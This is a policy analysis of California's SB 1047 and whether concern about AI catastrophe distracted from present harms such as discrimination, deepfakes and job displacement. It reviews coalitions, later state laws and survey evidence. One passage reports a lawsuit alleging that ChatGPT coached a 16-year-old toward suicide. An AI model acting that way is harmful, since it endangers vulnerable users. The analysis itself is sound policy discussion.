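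Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, told ABC News that she was glad to see a bill that dealt with harms "before they go into the market". She added that many current risks remained unaddressed, such as bias in the algorithms used to set workers' pay or determine who gets healthcare. She did not present this as a reason to drop the bill. She thought the states had an important role because Congress was "kind of stuck". Lofgren, by contrast, wanted to leave such rules to the federal government.

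The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure of the data used to train AI, had admired the original bill even though it did not cover training data. Its founders became disillusioned in August. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) wrote in *California SB 1047* that lobbying by the technology industry had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They regretted the loss of the proposed state agency and compared the amended bill to a law that holds an oil company responsible for negligent drilling only after a spill.

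The comparison was too harsh, because the attorney general could still have sought a court order before anyone was hurt, but the threat of a fine had become much weaker.

The two founders also feared that lawmakers would pass the diluted bill and then ignore AI in later sessions, believing that SB 1047 "took care of all that". This is a form of crowding out, the claim that attention or lawmaking devoted to catastrophic harm leaves less for present harms. In the usual version of the critique, frightening talk distracts people. The founders worried instead about complacency, which a stronger bill might have caused just as much. They still did not call for a veto. They hoped California would build on the bill if it passed, and they supported AB 2013, a separate bill on training data.

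Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, objected to the bill's drafting. He told Goldman that the aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with the company's earlier positions, but he thought its drafters had misunderstood who trains large models. Companies train them to sell products, but public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train them, and regulators depend on that work to understand the technology.

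In 2024 few such groups could have spent $100 million on computing for one model, so the bill would have affected hardly any of them at first. The objection would have mattered more if governments had begun paying for public models on that scale. Hugging Face also had a business interest, because it runs a platform where developers share open models. But Jernite's criticism is easy to check against the bill, which had no exemption for noncommercial developers.

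### Which side were civil society groups on?

The legislature's committees list the organizations that formally support or oppose each bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April list for SB 1047 had 41 supporters and nine opponents. An Assembly committee's June list had 39 supporters and 19 opponents, along with two groups that would support the bill if lawmakers amended it and two that would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it.

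Every opponent on both lists represented business. They included technology associations, the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply traffic safety equipment. No union, civil rights organization or digital rights group registered against the bill.

The bill had many supporters, but they came from a fairly narrow cross-section of society. Most were AI safety organizations, student groups, startups and investors. The committee lists also included a few organizations with other concerns, and more of these joined later. The table combines the committee lists with groups' public statements and a list from the bill's sponsors, quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* (2024).

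| Group | Main concern | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| SEIU California | Service workers | Support |
| SAG-AFTRA | Film and television performers | Support |
| Iron Workers, UFCW (food and retail workers), California Federation of Labor Unions | Labor | Support |
| National Organization for Women | Women's rights | Support |
| Latino Community Foundation | Latino communities | Support |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, Oakland Privacy | Digital rights and privacy | Support if amended (June) |
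| Transparency Coalition | Training data | Too weak, but a possible foundation |
| AI Now Institute | Accountability of AI companies | Welcomed prevention, not registered |
| DAIR | Harms of AI to marginalized groups | Not registered |
| TechEquity | Technology's effects on work and housing | Not registered |

Most of the groups concerned with present harms that took a position supported the bill, while several prominent ones stayed out of the formal process. A group missing from the register may still have had an opinion, as AI Now did. A small nonprofit, for example, may have chosen to work on other bills instead. The two lists predate the August amendments, so they do not show whether the Electronic Frontier Foundation got the changes it wanted.

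Both committees quoted TechEquity's general principles for AI policy at length, including the principle that developers must bear the burden of proving their tools harmless. In the next paragraph of each analysis, the committees wrote that regulation is "especially urgent" because of existential risks. TechEquity appears on neither list, though a hurried reader could easily have mistaken it for a supporter of the bill.

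No group whose main work is fighting discrimination in court or in the legislature registered a position on the bill, even though critics said discrimination was one of the main harms it neglected. Of the groups that did register, the Latino Community Foundation came closest to that description. The lists of supporters and opponents therefore provide no evidence that civil rights groups saw SB 1047 as a threat to their own work, but Wiener's allies cannot claim those groups' backing either.

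### Why unions and women's groups supported the bill

SAG-AFTRA had more direct experience of AI's present harms than almost any other organization in the debate. Its members went on strike in 2023, partly over digital copies of actors, and won a rule that studios must get an actor's consent and pay for such copies. In its letter to Newsom, which The Verge published, the union said its members had suffered from deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. It asked him to sign SB 1047, which addressed neither harm, and called the bill "a measured first step".

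The union had also endorsed a bill on digital replicas that was on Newsom's desk at the same time as SB 1047, so it could support both. The National Organization for Women (NOW) had campaigned to ban nonconsensual deepfakes. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. In her letter to Newsom, she wrote that the dangers experts warned of "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women".

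Nunes expected disasters to hurt the same people whom AI was already hurting, which undermines the usual opposition between the two kinds of harm. AI ethics critics present catastrophe as a worry of the privileged, who can overlook present suffering. Nunes gave no evidence for her view in the passages The Verge quoted, but it is plausible. A long blackout is much harder on someone who depends on a home ventilator and can't afford a generator than on someone who can drive to a hotel.

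Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women in California, compared AI with social media, as Wiener had in 2023. Its founder, Valerie McGinty, said that social media had done children "incredible harm" that was proving difficult to reverse, and that she did not want to be "stuck playing catch up again".

These endorsements are good evidence against the priority claim, because organizations that represent people harmed by deepfakes or automation had strong reason to notice if SB 1047 came at those people's expense. The endorsements are much weaker evidence that AI catastrophe is likely. NOW said that experts' warnings had prompted it to act, and Fund Her wrote of a race to develop "the first independent thinking AI", the kind of language that Bender and Hanna consider hype. A critic could answer that the unions and women's groups, like Sanders, had believed the wrong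 experts. The Verge also suggested that the groups saw strategic value in joining the coalition.

The California chapter of the National Association of Women Business Owners disagreed with other women's organizations and asked the Assembly to vote no. Like the other opponents, it represented businesses. NAWBO-CA (2024) argued that women who used AI in their businesses would risk violating the bill's certification requirements. But those requirements applied to developers of the largest models, so a bakery owner who used a chatbot to write advertisements would not have had to certify anything.

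### How safety advocates answered the charges about motive and money

Some facts supported the critics of the bill's backers. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and Musk supported the bill.

The bill's supporters responded mostly by discussing the bill itself. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the center's political arm, told KQED that people did not have to find "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible to support it. He pointed to "relatively banal" catastrophes, such as a foreign state using AI to bring down critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said that most of the companies were already testing their models for safety under President Biden's 2023 executive order, and that SB 1047 would make this a legal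 duty that a later administration could not cancel. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Calvin's answer rebuts the ideological part of the critique, because a voter with no interest in digital people or the far future can still want to prevent power outages. But his answer doesn't address the complaint about influence. A foundation's money can put a reasonable bill on the agenda as easily as a bad one, while equally reasonable bills without rich backers wait.

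Supporters could also point to positions that were awkward for AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, the target of the 2023 statement, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee in support of the bill but asked lawmakers to remove the $500 million damage threshold, a change that would have made developers guard against smaller disasters too. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The institute warned that if the cluster depended on private donations, the large technology companies that the bill regulated could gain influence over it. An organization that wanted to use fear of AI to help those companies would have had little reason to take either position.

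Opponents of the bill had funders too. In Consumer Watchdog's *Will Newsom Sign These Tech Bills?*, Justin Kloczko cited an analysis by the liberal magazine *The American Prospect* of donations to Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna, three of the House members who had asked for a veto. Nearly half of their 20 largest career donation totals came from technology and software companies. Kloczko also noted that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbying firm whose head was close to Newsom.

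The other side also took money, but that does not make the safety groups independent of their donors. Labor's support is a better answer to the charge that a narrow circle was behind the bill. Unions are funded mainly by their members' dues, and SEIU, with nearly two million members nationwide, did not need money from an effective altruist foundation to take a position. But SEIU California was not on the April list and had joined by June, after the sponsors had settled what kind of bill it would be. The unions' support shows that the bill appealed to people outside the circle that proposed it, but not that those people would have proposed the same bill.

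## Did California neglect present harms?

Lofgren named five harms that she thought SB 1047 ignored: misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and job displacement. California addressed them unevenly. In 2024 Newsom signed many laws against deepfakes and a few against election misinformation. But the main bill on discrimination failed, and a bill to keep human drivers in self-driving trucks did not become law. Neither Wiener's list of pending bills nor the governor's list of new laws included anything on AI's environmental impact. Over the next two years the state added protections for workers, for patients, and for children who talk to chatbots, but repeated attempts to pass a broad law on automated decisions failed.

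### The AI bills of 2024

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), his answer to Lofgren, Wiener named nine other pending AI bills, five of which became law. All nine are marked with an asterisk in the table below. Most of the other bills come from *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which Newsom's office published the day he vetoed SB 1047. The office counted 17 new AI laws but listed 18. The table omits four of those: two about AI in schools, one that gives California law a single definition of AI, and one that clarifies that the state's privacy law covers personal information stored in AI systems.

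| Harm or subject | Bill | What it does or would have done | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | SB 926 | Makes it a crime to create and share realistic fake sexual images of a person | Signed |
| Sexual deepfakes | SB 981 | Makes social media platforms take reports of such images and remove them | Signed |
| Sexual deepfakes | AB 1831, SB 1381 | Extend child pornography law to AI-generated material | Signed |
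| Sexual deepfakes | AB 1856\*, SB 933\* | Similar changes to the criminal law | Not on the governor's list |
| Copied voices and likenesses | AB 1836\*, AB 2602 | Restrict digital replicas of dead and living performers | Signed |
| Election misinformation | AB 2355\* | Makes political committees disclose AI-generated content in their ads | Signed |
| Election misinformation | AB 2655\* | Makes large platforms remove or label deceptive election content | Signed |
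| Election misinformation | AB 2839\* | Bans deceptive AI-made election material for a period around elections | Signed |
| Unlabeled AI content | SB 942\* | Makes AI companies mark their systems' output and offer detection tools | Signed |
| Unlabeled AI content | AB 3211\* | Further labeling duties | The Senate did not take it up |
| Discrimination | AB 2930\* | Impact assessments for automated decisions | Shelved |
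| Training data | AB 2013 | Makes developers of generative AI describe their training data | Signed |
| Health care | AB 3030, SB 1120 | Disclosure of AI-written messages to patients; limits on insurers' use of AI | Signed |
| Job displacement | Self-driving trucks bill | A human on board | Passed, but did not become law |
| Government use of AI | SB 896 | Disclosure by state agencies; study of AI threats to infrastructure | Signed |
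| Government use of AI | SB 892 | Standards for public AI contracts | Passed, but not on the governor's list |
| Environmental impact | None on either list | | |
| Catastrophic harm | SB 1047 | Safety duties for developers of the largest models | Vetoed |

Ten of the 18 new laws concerned deepfakes, digital replicas or the labeling of synthetic media, so the charge that California neglected non-consensual deepfakes is wrong. The man in the earlier example who posts a fake nude picture of a former partner could now face prosecution under SB 926 if the picture caused her serious distress and he knew or should have known that it would. Two of the deepfake bills in Wiener's letter are not on the governor's list, but SB 926, AB 1831 and SB 1381 cover much of the same conduct.

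Laws of this kind are relatively easy to pass because everyone can recognize the victims, almost nobody defends the conduct, and most of the burden falls on the person who made the fake.

The laws on election misinformation faced a different obstacle in the courts. A federal judge had blocked one of them by early October 2024, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. In August 2025 the court struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds and AB 2655 because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. More attention from legislators would not have solved this problem, because the Constitution limits what a state can do about political falsehoods.

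Industry opposition doesn't explain every failure. CalMatters (2024) reported that Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported AB 3211, but the Senate let it die. Buffy Wicks, who introduced the bill, said she would try again.

One of the signed laws, SB 896, dealt partly with catastrophic harm. It requires the state's emergency services office to study AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could lead to mass casualties.

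### The evidence of discrimination

By 2024, discrimination by software had been documented for years. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024), an analysis of AB 2930, gives several examples. In 2014, Amazon's engineers began building a program to score job applicants from one to five stars. They trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and by 2015 the company had realized that the program was marking women down for technical jobs. In 2022, Meta settled federal claims that its algorithms had chosen who saw housing ads partly by race, national origin and sex. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Greenlining Institute cited software used by courts to predict reoffending, which had wrongly predicted that Black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to commit another crime.

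None of these systems was a frontier model. Amazon built its hiring program years before anyone spent $100 million training a model, so SB 1047 would not have covered it even if Wiener had added discrimination to the definition of critical harm. Evelina Ayrapetyan (2024), a researcher at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote in *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination* that automated decision systems, and not generative AI, were determining whether millions of Americans got housing, credit, jobs and places in schools. A bill on discrimination had to regulate those systems, so it had to be separate from SB 1047.

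It is much harder to say how common such discrimination is. In May 2025 the California Department of Technology reported that no state agency used a high-risk automated system. LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*, a republished CalMatters article, noted historical evidence to the contrary. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at UC Berkeley who has audited algorithms for discrimination, told CalMatters that she could appeal a landlord's rejection only if she knew that an AI system was behind it. Cases are hard to count for the same reason. A tenant who never learns that software rejected her won't file a complaint, so her case won't appear in anyone's statistics.

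In 2024, legislators gave up one chance to require some disclosure about automated decision systems. AB 2013, the bill on training data, originally covered these systems as well as generative AI. According to Ayrapetyan, legislators narrowed it to generative AI, and it then passed both houses with no votes against it.

### What AB 2930 required

The bill that dealt with discrimination directly was AB 2930. Its author was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from San Ramon who led the Assembly's privacy committee. It covered any AI system that made a "consequential decision" about a person, or was a substantial factor in one. These were decisions that seriously affect someone's life, such as whether she gets a job, a loan, an apartment or a government benefit. In the version of June 2024, the bill worked as follows:

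1. Before offering such a system to customers, its developer had to write an impact assessment. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, analyze the risk of unlawful discrimination, and explain what the developer had done to reduce it. The developer had to repeat the exercise every year.
2. A business or agency using the system had to do its own assessment, unless it used the system unmodified, for the intended purpose, and had the developer's documentation.
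3. If an assessment revealed a reasonable risk of discrimination, the developer couldn't offer the system, and the customer couldn't use it, until they had mitigated the risk.
4. The user of the system had to tell people in advance that software would help decide their case. Afterwards it had to explain the main factors and let them correct wrong data. If the software made the decision alone, people could ask for another process where that was technically feasible.

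The state's privacy agency could impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and each day of using a system without submitting the required assessment counted as a separate violation. Public prosecutors could seek $25,000 per violation for actual discrimination, after giving the company 45 days to fix the problem. Businesses with fewer than 55 employees were exempt from most of the duties, unless their systems had affected at least 1,000 people in the past year.

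Discrimination was a documented harm, but AB 2930, the best-known bill against it, was thus an anticipatory rule, like Wiener's SB 1047. A bank that had never turned anyone down unfairly would still have had to check its software for bias before using it. Both bills would have required companies to assess a risk, record their findings, and withhold the product if the risk was unreasonable.

### Who opposed it, and how it failed

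The Assembly passed AB 2930 by 50 votes to 14. By July the Senate committee counted about a dozen supporters, including Legal Aid at Work and Equal Rights Advocates, and 26 opponents. Most opponents were banks, insurers, hospitals and their trade associations, which asked for exemptions, arguing that other laws already regulated their industries.

Google argued that discrimination was illegal with or without AI, and that California should clarify its civil rights laws if anyone doubted this. It worried that the bill's original definition, which covered "unjustified" as well as unlawful differences in treatment, would set a stricter standard for software than for people. Bauer-Kahan agreed to limit the definition to unlawful differences. The Consumer Technology Association objected that companies would have to assess every system, however small the risk.

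These arguments resemble those against SB 1047. Google wanted the law to punish the harmful act rather than regulate the tool, and Ng had made roughly the same argument about electric motors and blenders. Opponents made this case against anticipatory rules for both present harms, such as a rejected loan application, and catastrophic ones, such as a biological attack.

The opponents also included two civil liberties groups, ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, so the fight was not simply industry against civil society. The committee's analysis does not record the two groups' reasons. By contrast, no digital rights group had registered opposition to SB 1047.

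On August 15 the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed the bill to employment. CalMatters reported that two state agencies were already drafting rules expected to curb job discrimination, so the narrower bill would have done much less than the original. By the end of the month nearly 100 companies opposed it, including Pfizer, Genentech, Blue Shield of California and the dating app Bumble. Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill and promised to introduce a stronger one the next year. Senators moved it to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024).

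AB 2930 drew broad opposition because it put direct duties on nearly any sizable company that used software to choose employees, customers or patients. SB 1047 put such duties on only a handful of developers, so far fewer companies had a reason to hire a lobbyist.

### Did SB 1047 get in its way?

If SB 1047 kept AB 2930 from passing, the priority claim would be right in at least one important case. Some people saw a connection between the two. Alex Hanna, the sociologist at DAIR, told CalMatters that SB 1047 "got the most noise for God knows what reason", and that it showed lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. She would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations. Ayrapetyan wrote that national attention to SB 1047 had overshadowed other important AI bills.

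Neither of them claimed that SB 1047 caused AB 2930 to fail, and CalMatters didn't suggest it either in reporting the failure. Ayrapetyan said the bill failed because it was hard to write one law for so many industries and because legislators lacked expertise in how each industry used the technology.

The timing also counts against the idea. Bauer-Kahan's very similar 2023 bill, AB 331, died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. A third version stalled in 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. SB 53, a milder successor to Wiener's bill, passed that year, so 2025 is not a perfect test. But Bauer-Kahan's proposal faced the same opponents in each session, whatever else was on the agenda.

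The bills also did not compete for the same committee's time at the decisive moment, since the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed AB 2930 while SB 1047 was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Some organizations backed both causes. Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 and supported AB 2930. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which lobbied for AB 2930, said its failure left "gaping holes" in California's rules on AI, but she described the passage of SB 1047 as important progress.

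SB 1047 may also have affected AB 2930 less directly. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that SB 1047 had drawn more disdain from technology companies and investors than any other AI bill that year. This opposition could have hurt AB 2930 if senators were reluctant to offend the industry twice in one week, but it could just as easily have helped by keeping lobbyists busy with SB 1047. There is no good evidence for either effect.

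### 2025: a delay, a veto and a chatbot law

Bauer-Kahan's new bill, AB 1018, would have given people notice of important automated decisions, a way to appeal them, and the right to have errors corrected within 30 days. TechEquity sponsored it with SEIU California, which had supported SB 1047 the year before. The Assembly passed it 50 to 16 in June, according to the California Legislature's *Automated decision systems* (2025).

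More than 70 organizations opposed it in the Senate. Hospitals, Kaiser Permanente and the health software company Epic said it would raise costs and interfere with care. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and Nvidia, ran video ads against it. The policymaking body of the state's courts estimated that it could cost the state up to $300 million a year and warned that judges might lose the tools they use to assess defendants before trial. Gordon said she had never seen so many lobbyists trying to kill an AI bill.

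In early September, senators exempted generative AI from the bill and delayed an audit requirement until 2030. These changes weren't enough, and on September 12 Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill to the following year to allow more talks with its opponents and with Newsom. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to the technology industry's concerns.

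Raji blamed corporate influence too, but she also told CalMatters it was disappointing that AB 1018 wasn't "the priority for AI policy folks". Of all those who commented on these bills, she came closest to alleging that other priorities had crowded out present harms, though she did not say what those people were working on instead.

Bills to protect workers did little better that year. SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have made employers disclose automated systems 30 days before using them. To get it through the legislature, McNerney dropped provisions that would have let workers appeal decisions made by AI and banned the use of software to predict their political beliefs or emotional state. Newsom vetoed it anyway. A bill to limit surveillance in places such as locker rooms and break rooms failed, and the bill to keep human drivers in self-driving trucks failed for the third year in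 a row.

The state moved faster on chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Within days, legislative committees approved several bills on children and chatbots, according to LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI manipulated prices*. One would set a protocol for companion chatbots to follow when a user brings up suicide. SB 243, the companion chatbot law, came out of this effort.

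Lofgren's list of five harms from a year earlier did not include harm from companion chatbots. A list of present harms goes out of date, and a legislature that had dealt with all five by the end of 2024 would still have had no law to protect a boy in Raine's position.

### 2026: workers, patients and children

Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025, and in 2026 the legislature added laws on AI at work. The most important was SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Newsom signed on September 30 over CalChamber's opposition. It bars employers from firing or disciplining someone based solely on an automated system's output. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, wrote that no other state had such a ban. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must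 corroborate the result, and the employer must notify the worker and, on request, describe the data used.

Other laws signed that day also covered ground that critics had called neglected. AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their brains, except for safety, as Tobey and colleagues explained. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes these among others:

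- Employers must say when an AI system is the cause of a mass layoff or relocation.
- Developers of software that helps doctors make decisions must take reasonable steps to reduce foreseeable bias.
- The laws against impersonation now cover AI deepfakes.

The layoff rule is the closest California has come to addressing job displacement. It should improve the evidence, though it doesn't save anyone's job. Without it, a company that cuts 300 positions can cite restructuring, a weak market or new software, and outsiders can only guess how many of the jobs went to AI. Once employers have a legal duty to name AI as the cause, the state can start counting those job losses.

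On environmental impact, California enacted new laws on data centers during Newsom's last session, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026). Lofgren had complained of neglect two years earlier.

The strictest of the laws, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, protects children. It requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to young users, verify ages, limit by default how long a child can chat, and undergo independent safety audits. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that a child who suffers actual harm can sue under it, while state agencies or the attorney general enforce the session's other new AI and privacy laws. Risk assessments and outside audits were also central to SB 1047. Legislators evidently thought these tools suited present harms too, since they adopted them for chatbots.

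AB 1018 came back too, but the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) reported in August that new amendments had substantially narrowed it. As of August 30, a day before the session ended, the bill was awaiting a final Senate vote, according to FastDemocracy. SB 1248, a separate bill on state agencies' automated decisions, had stopped in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May.

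### Did the laws amount to much?

Defenders of SB 1047 can point out that in 2024 Newsom signed 18 AI laws, nearly all of them about existing harms or everyday uses of AI, and vetoed the one bill devoted to disasters. This record suggests that the state was not preoccupied with catastrophe.

But the number of laws proves little, since one of the 18 only directs a commission to consider adding AI literacy to school curricula. Critics can reply that legislators passed the easy bills and weakened or abandoned the hard ones. The table compares some of the broader proposals with the laws the state had by October 2026.

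| Subject | Broader proposal | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All AI systems (AB 2013 as introduced) | Generative AI only |
| Automated decisions | Jobs, housing, credit, education, health care and more (AB 2930, AB 1018) | Firing and discipline (SB 947); bias in clinical software (SB 503) |
| Surveillance at work | Locker, lactation and break rooms (AB 1331 in 2025) | Bathrooms (AB 1331 in 2026) |
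| Reading workers' emotions | Ban on predictions about emotions, neural data and political beliefs (SB 7 as first written) | Ban on AI surveillance tools that infer emotions or collect neural data, except for safety (AB 1883) |

The critics are right about the pattern, though the last row shows exceptions. McNerney dropped the ban on predicting emotions in 2025 to save his bill, but much of the ban became law a year later in another bill. Even the narrow laws had value for the people they covered. Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, counted SB 947 and AB 1883 as victories for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had opposed AB 2930 two years earlier.

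This pattern is a poor argument against SB 1047 because the bill fits it too. In the spring of 2024, Gerard de Graaf, who headed the European Union's office in San Francisco, told CalMatters that three California bills would together achieve most of what the EU's AI Act set out to do: AB 2930 on discrimination, AB 3211 on labeling, and SB 1047. None became law. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all lobbied against both AB 2930 and SB 1047. In 2024 California was reluctant to place heavy duties on AI companies in advance, whether the harms were catastrophic or present.

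Lofgren's charge therefore has some force against California but little against SB 1047. The state did leave discrimination, jobs and the environment largely unaddressed in 2024. But the known causes were a large coalition of businesses and the difficulty of the subject, and the legislature would have faced both even without SB 1047.

Veena Dubal, a law professor at UC Irvine who studies technology and marginalized workers, mostly blamed the industry. She told CalMatters in 2024 that the legislature seemed to have been "captured by tech companies", and she doubted that California would lead in regulating generative AI. But she hoped that the laws protecting children would open the way to limits on AI elsewhere, including at work. SB 947 was a partial step toward such limits.

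Organized pressure strongly influenced which present harms California addressed. Unions presented Newsom with nine AI bills in 2026 and told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Newsom signed seven and vetoed two on health care. One beneficiary was Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente and whose hoarse voice has caused her problems with software that scores her empathy. She called the governor's decisions "a big win for us". The renters and loan applicants whom AB 2930 would have protected have no union to bargain for them, and many never find out that software was used to reject them.

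## Does concern about catastrophe distract from present harms?

Nobody has shown that SB 1047 caused California's anti-discrimination bill to fail, but critics also make the broader claim that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in June 2023, soon after leading researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

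The charge of distraction is a causal claim that present harms would have received more attention if people had worried less about catastrophe. But present harms may well get too little attention for other reasons, such as the business lobbying that weakened California's bills.

Comparing how much attention present harms received before and after 2023 can't show whether concern about catastrophe distracted from them. Suppose a legislature held ten hearings on AI in 2022, eight of them on present harms, and twenty in 2023, twelve of them on present harms. Present harms gained four hearings, but their share fell from 80 to 60 percent. The hearings on catastrophe displaced hearings on present harms if lawmakers would otherwise have held more on, say, deepfakes, but not if they would have held fewer hearings on AI.

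*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds the same gap in the usual argument. Critics say that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, puts technology executives in charge of the policy debate, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Uuk is not neutral, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but the paper's point about causes is sound.

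"Attention" can also mean what the public worries about, what journalists cover, what funders pay for, or what legislators work on. Researchers have run experiments only on the public's worries.

### What the public worries about

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3.

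The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential threats from AI. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the results.

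Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Not every study included all three questions. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance alone could produce such a result, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

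| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
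| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Ratings for immediate harm also rose in six of seven estimates, though only the increase in Study 1 was clearly more than chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, those ratings should have fallen.

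The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 repeated the question and found a slight rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the result is consistent with a drop of 0.2 points, which would be small on a ten-point scale, but not with a drop of 0.42.

In Study 3, participants in every group also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

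This is good evidence that warnings of extinction do not make people dismiss bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the politics of SB 1047. The headlines concerned existential threats, while the bill covered smaller disasters such as a blackout. Participants also answered after reading five headlines, not after years of coverage. Finally, they could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a senator with one technology aide has to divide that aide's time between bills.

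In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure legislators' priorities, research budgets or news coverage. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effect on funding and regulators as an open question, and cites other researchers who think influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

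The evidence has persuaded at least one prominent critic. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the paper by saying that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear had proved unfounded for advocacy groups as well as individuals. He said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together.

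### What journalists cover

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the harms reported in 12,385 news articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Among the American articles, 37 percent covered social, economic or environmental harms, and 31 percent covered malicious use. Discrimination and toxic content, misinformation, and the safety and failures of AI systems each appeared in about 20 percent. An article could count in more than one category.

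These figures combine catastrophic harms with other harms. The malicious-use category includes weapons, scams and disinformation, and the safety category includes both dangerous abilities and ordinary malfunctions. Within the safety category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable chatbots. The researchers also had to leave out most paywalled articles.

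Still, present harms received substantial news coverage during the period when warnings of extinction became prominent. The study doesn't track coverage month by month, so it can't show whether present harms would have received more coverage without those warnings.

### What people search for and funders pay for

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of Google searches and foundation grants. Its author worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the people worried about extinction. The analysis estimated how a rise in searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, organizations and people associated with present harms.

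For ten of the 14 search terms, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in Emily Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose. Interest in "AI ethics" fell slightly, and interest in copyright fell somewhat more, though people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The method works only if no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search at once, which is doubtful in a year with so much AI news.

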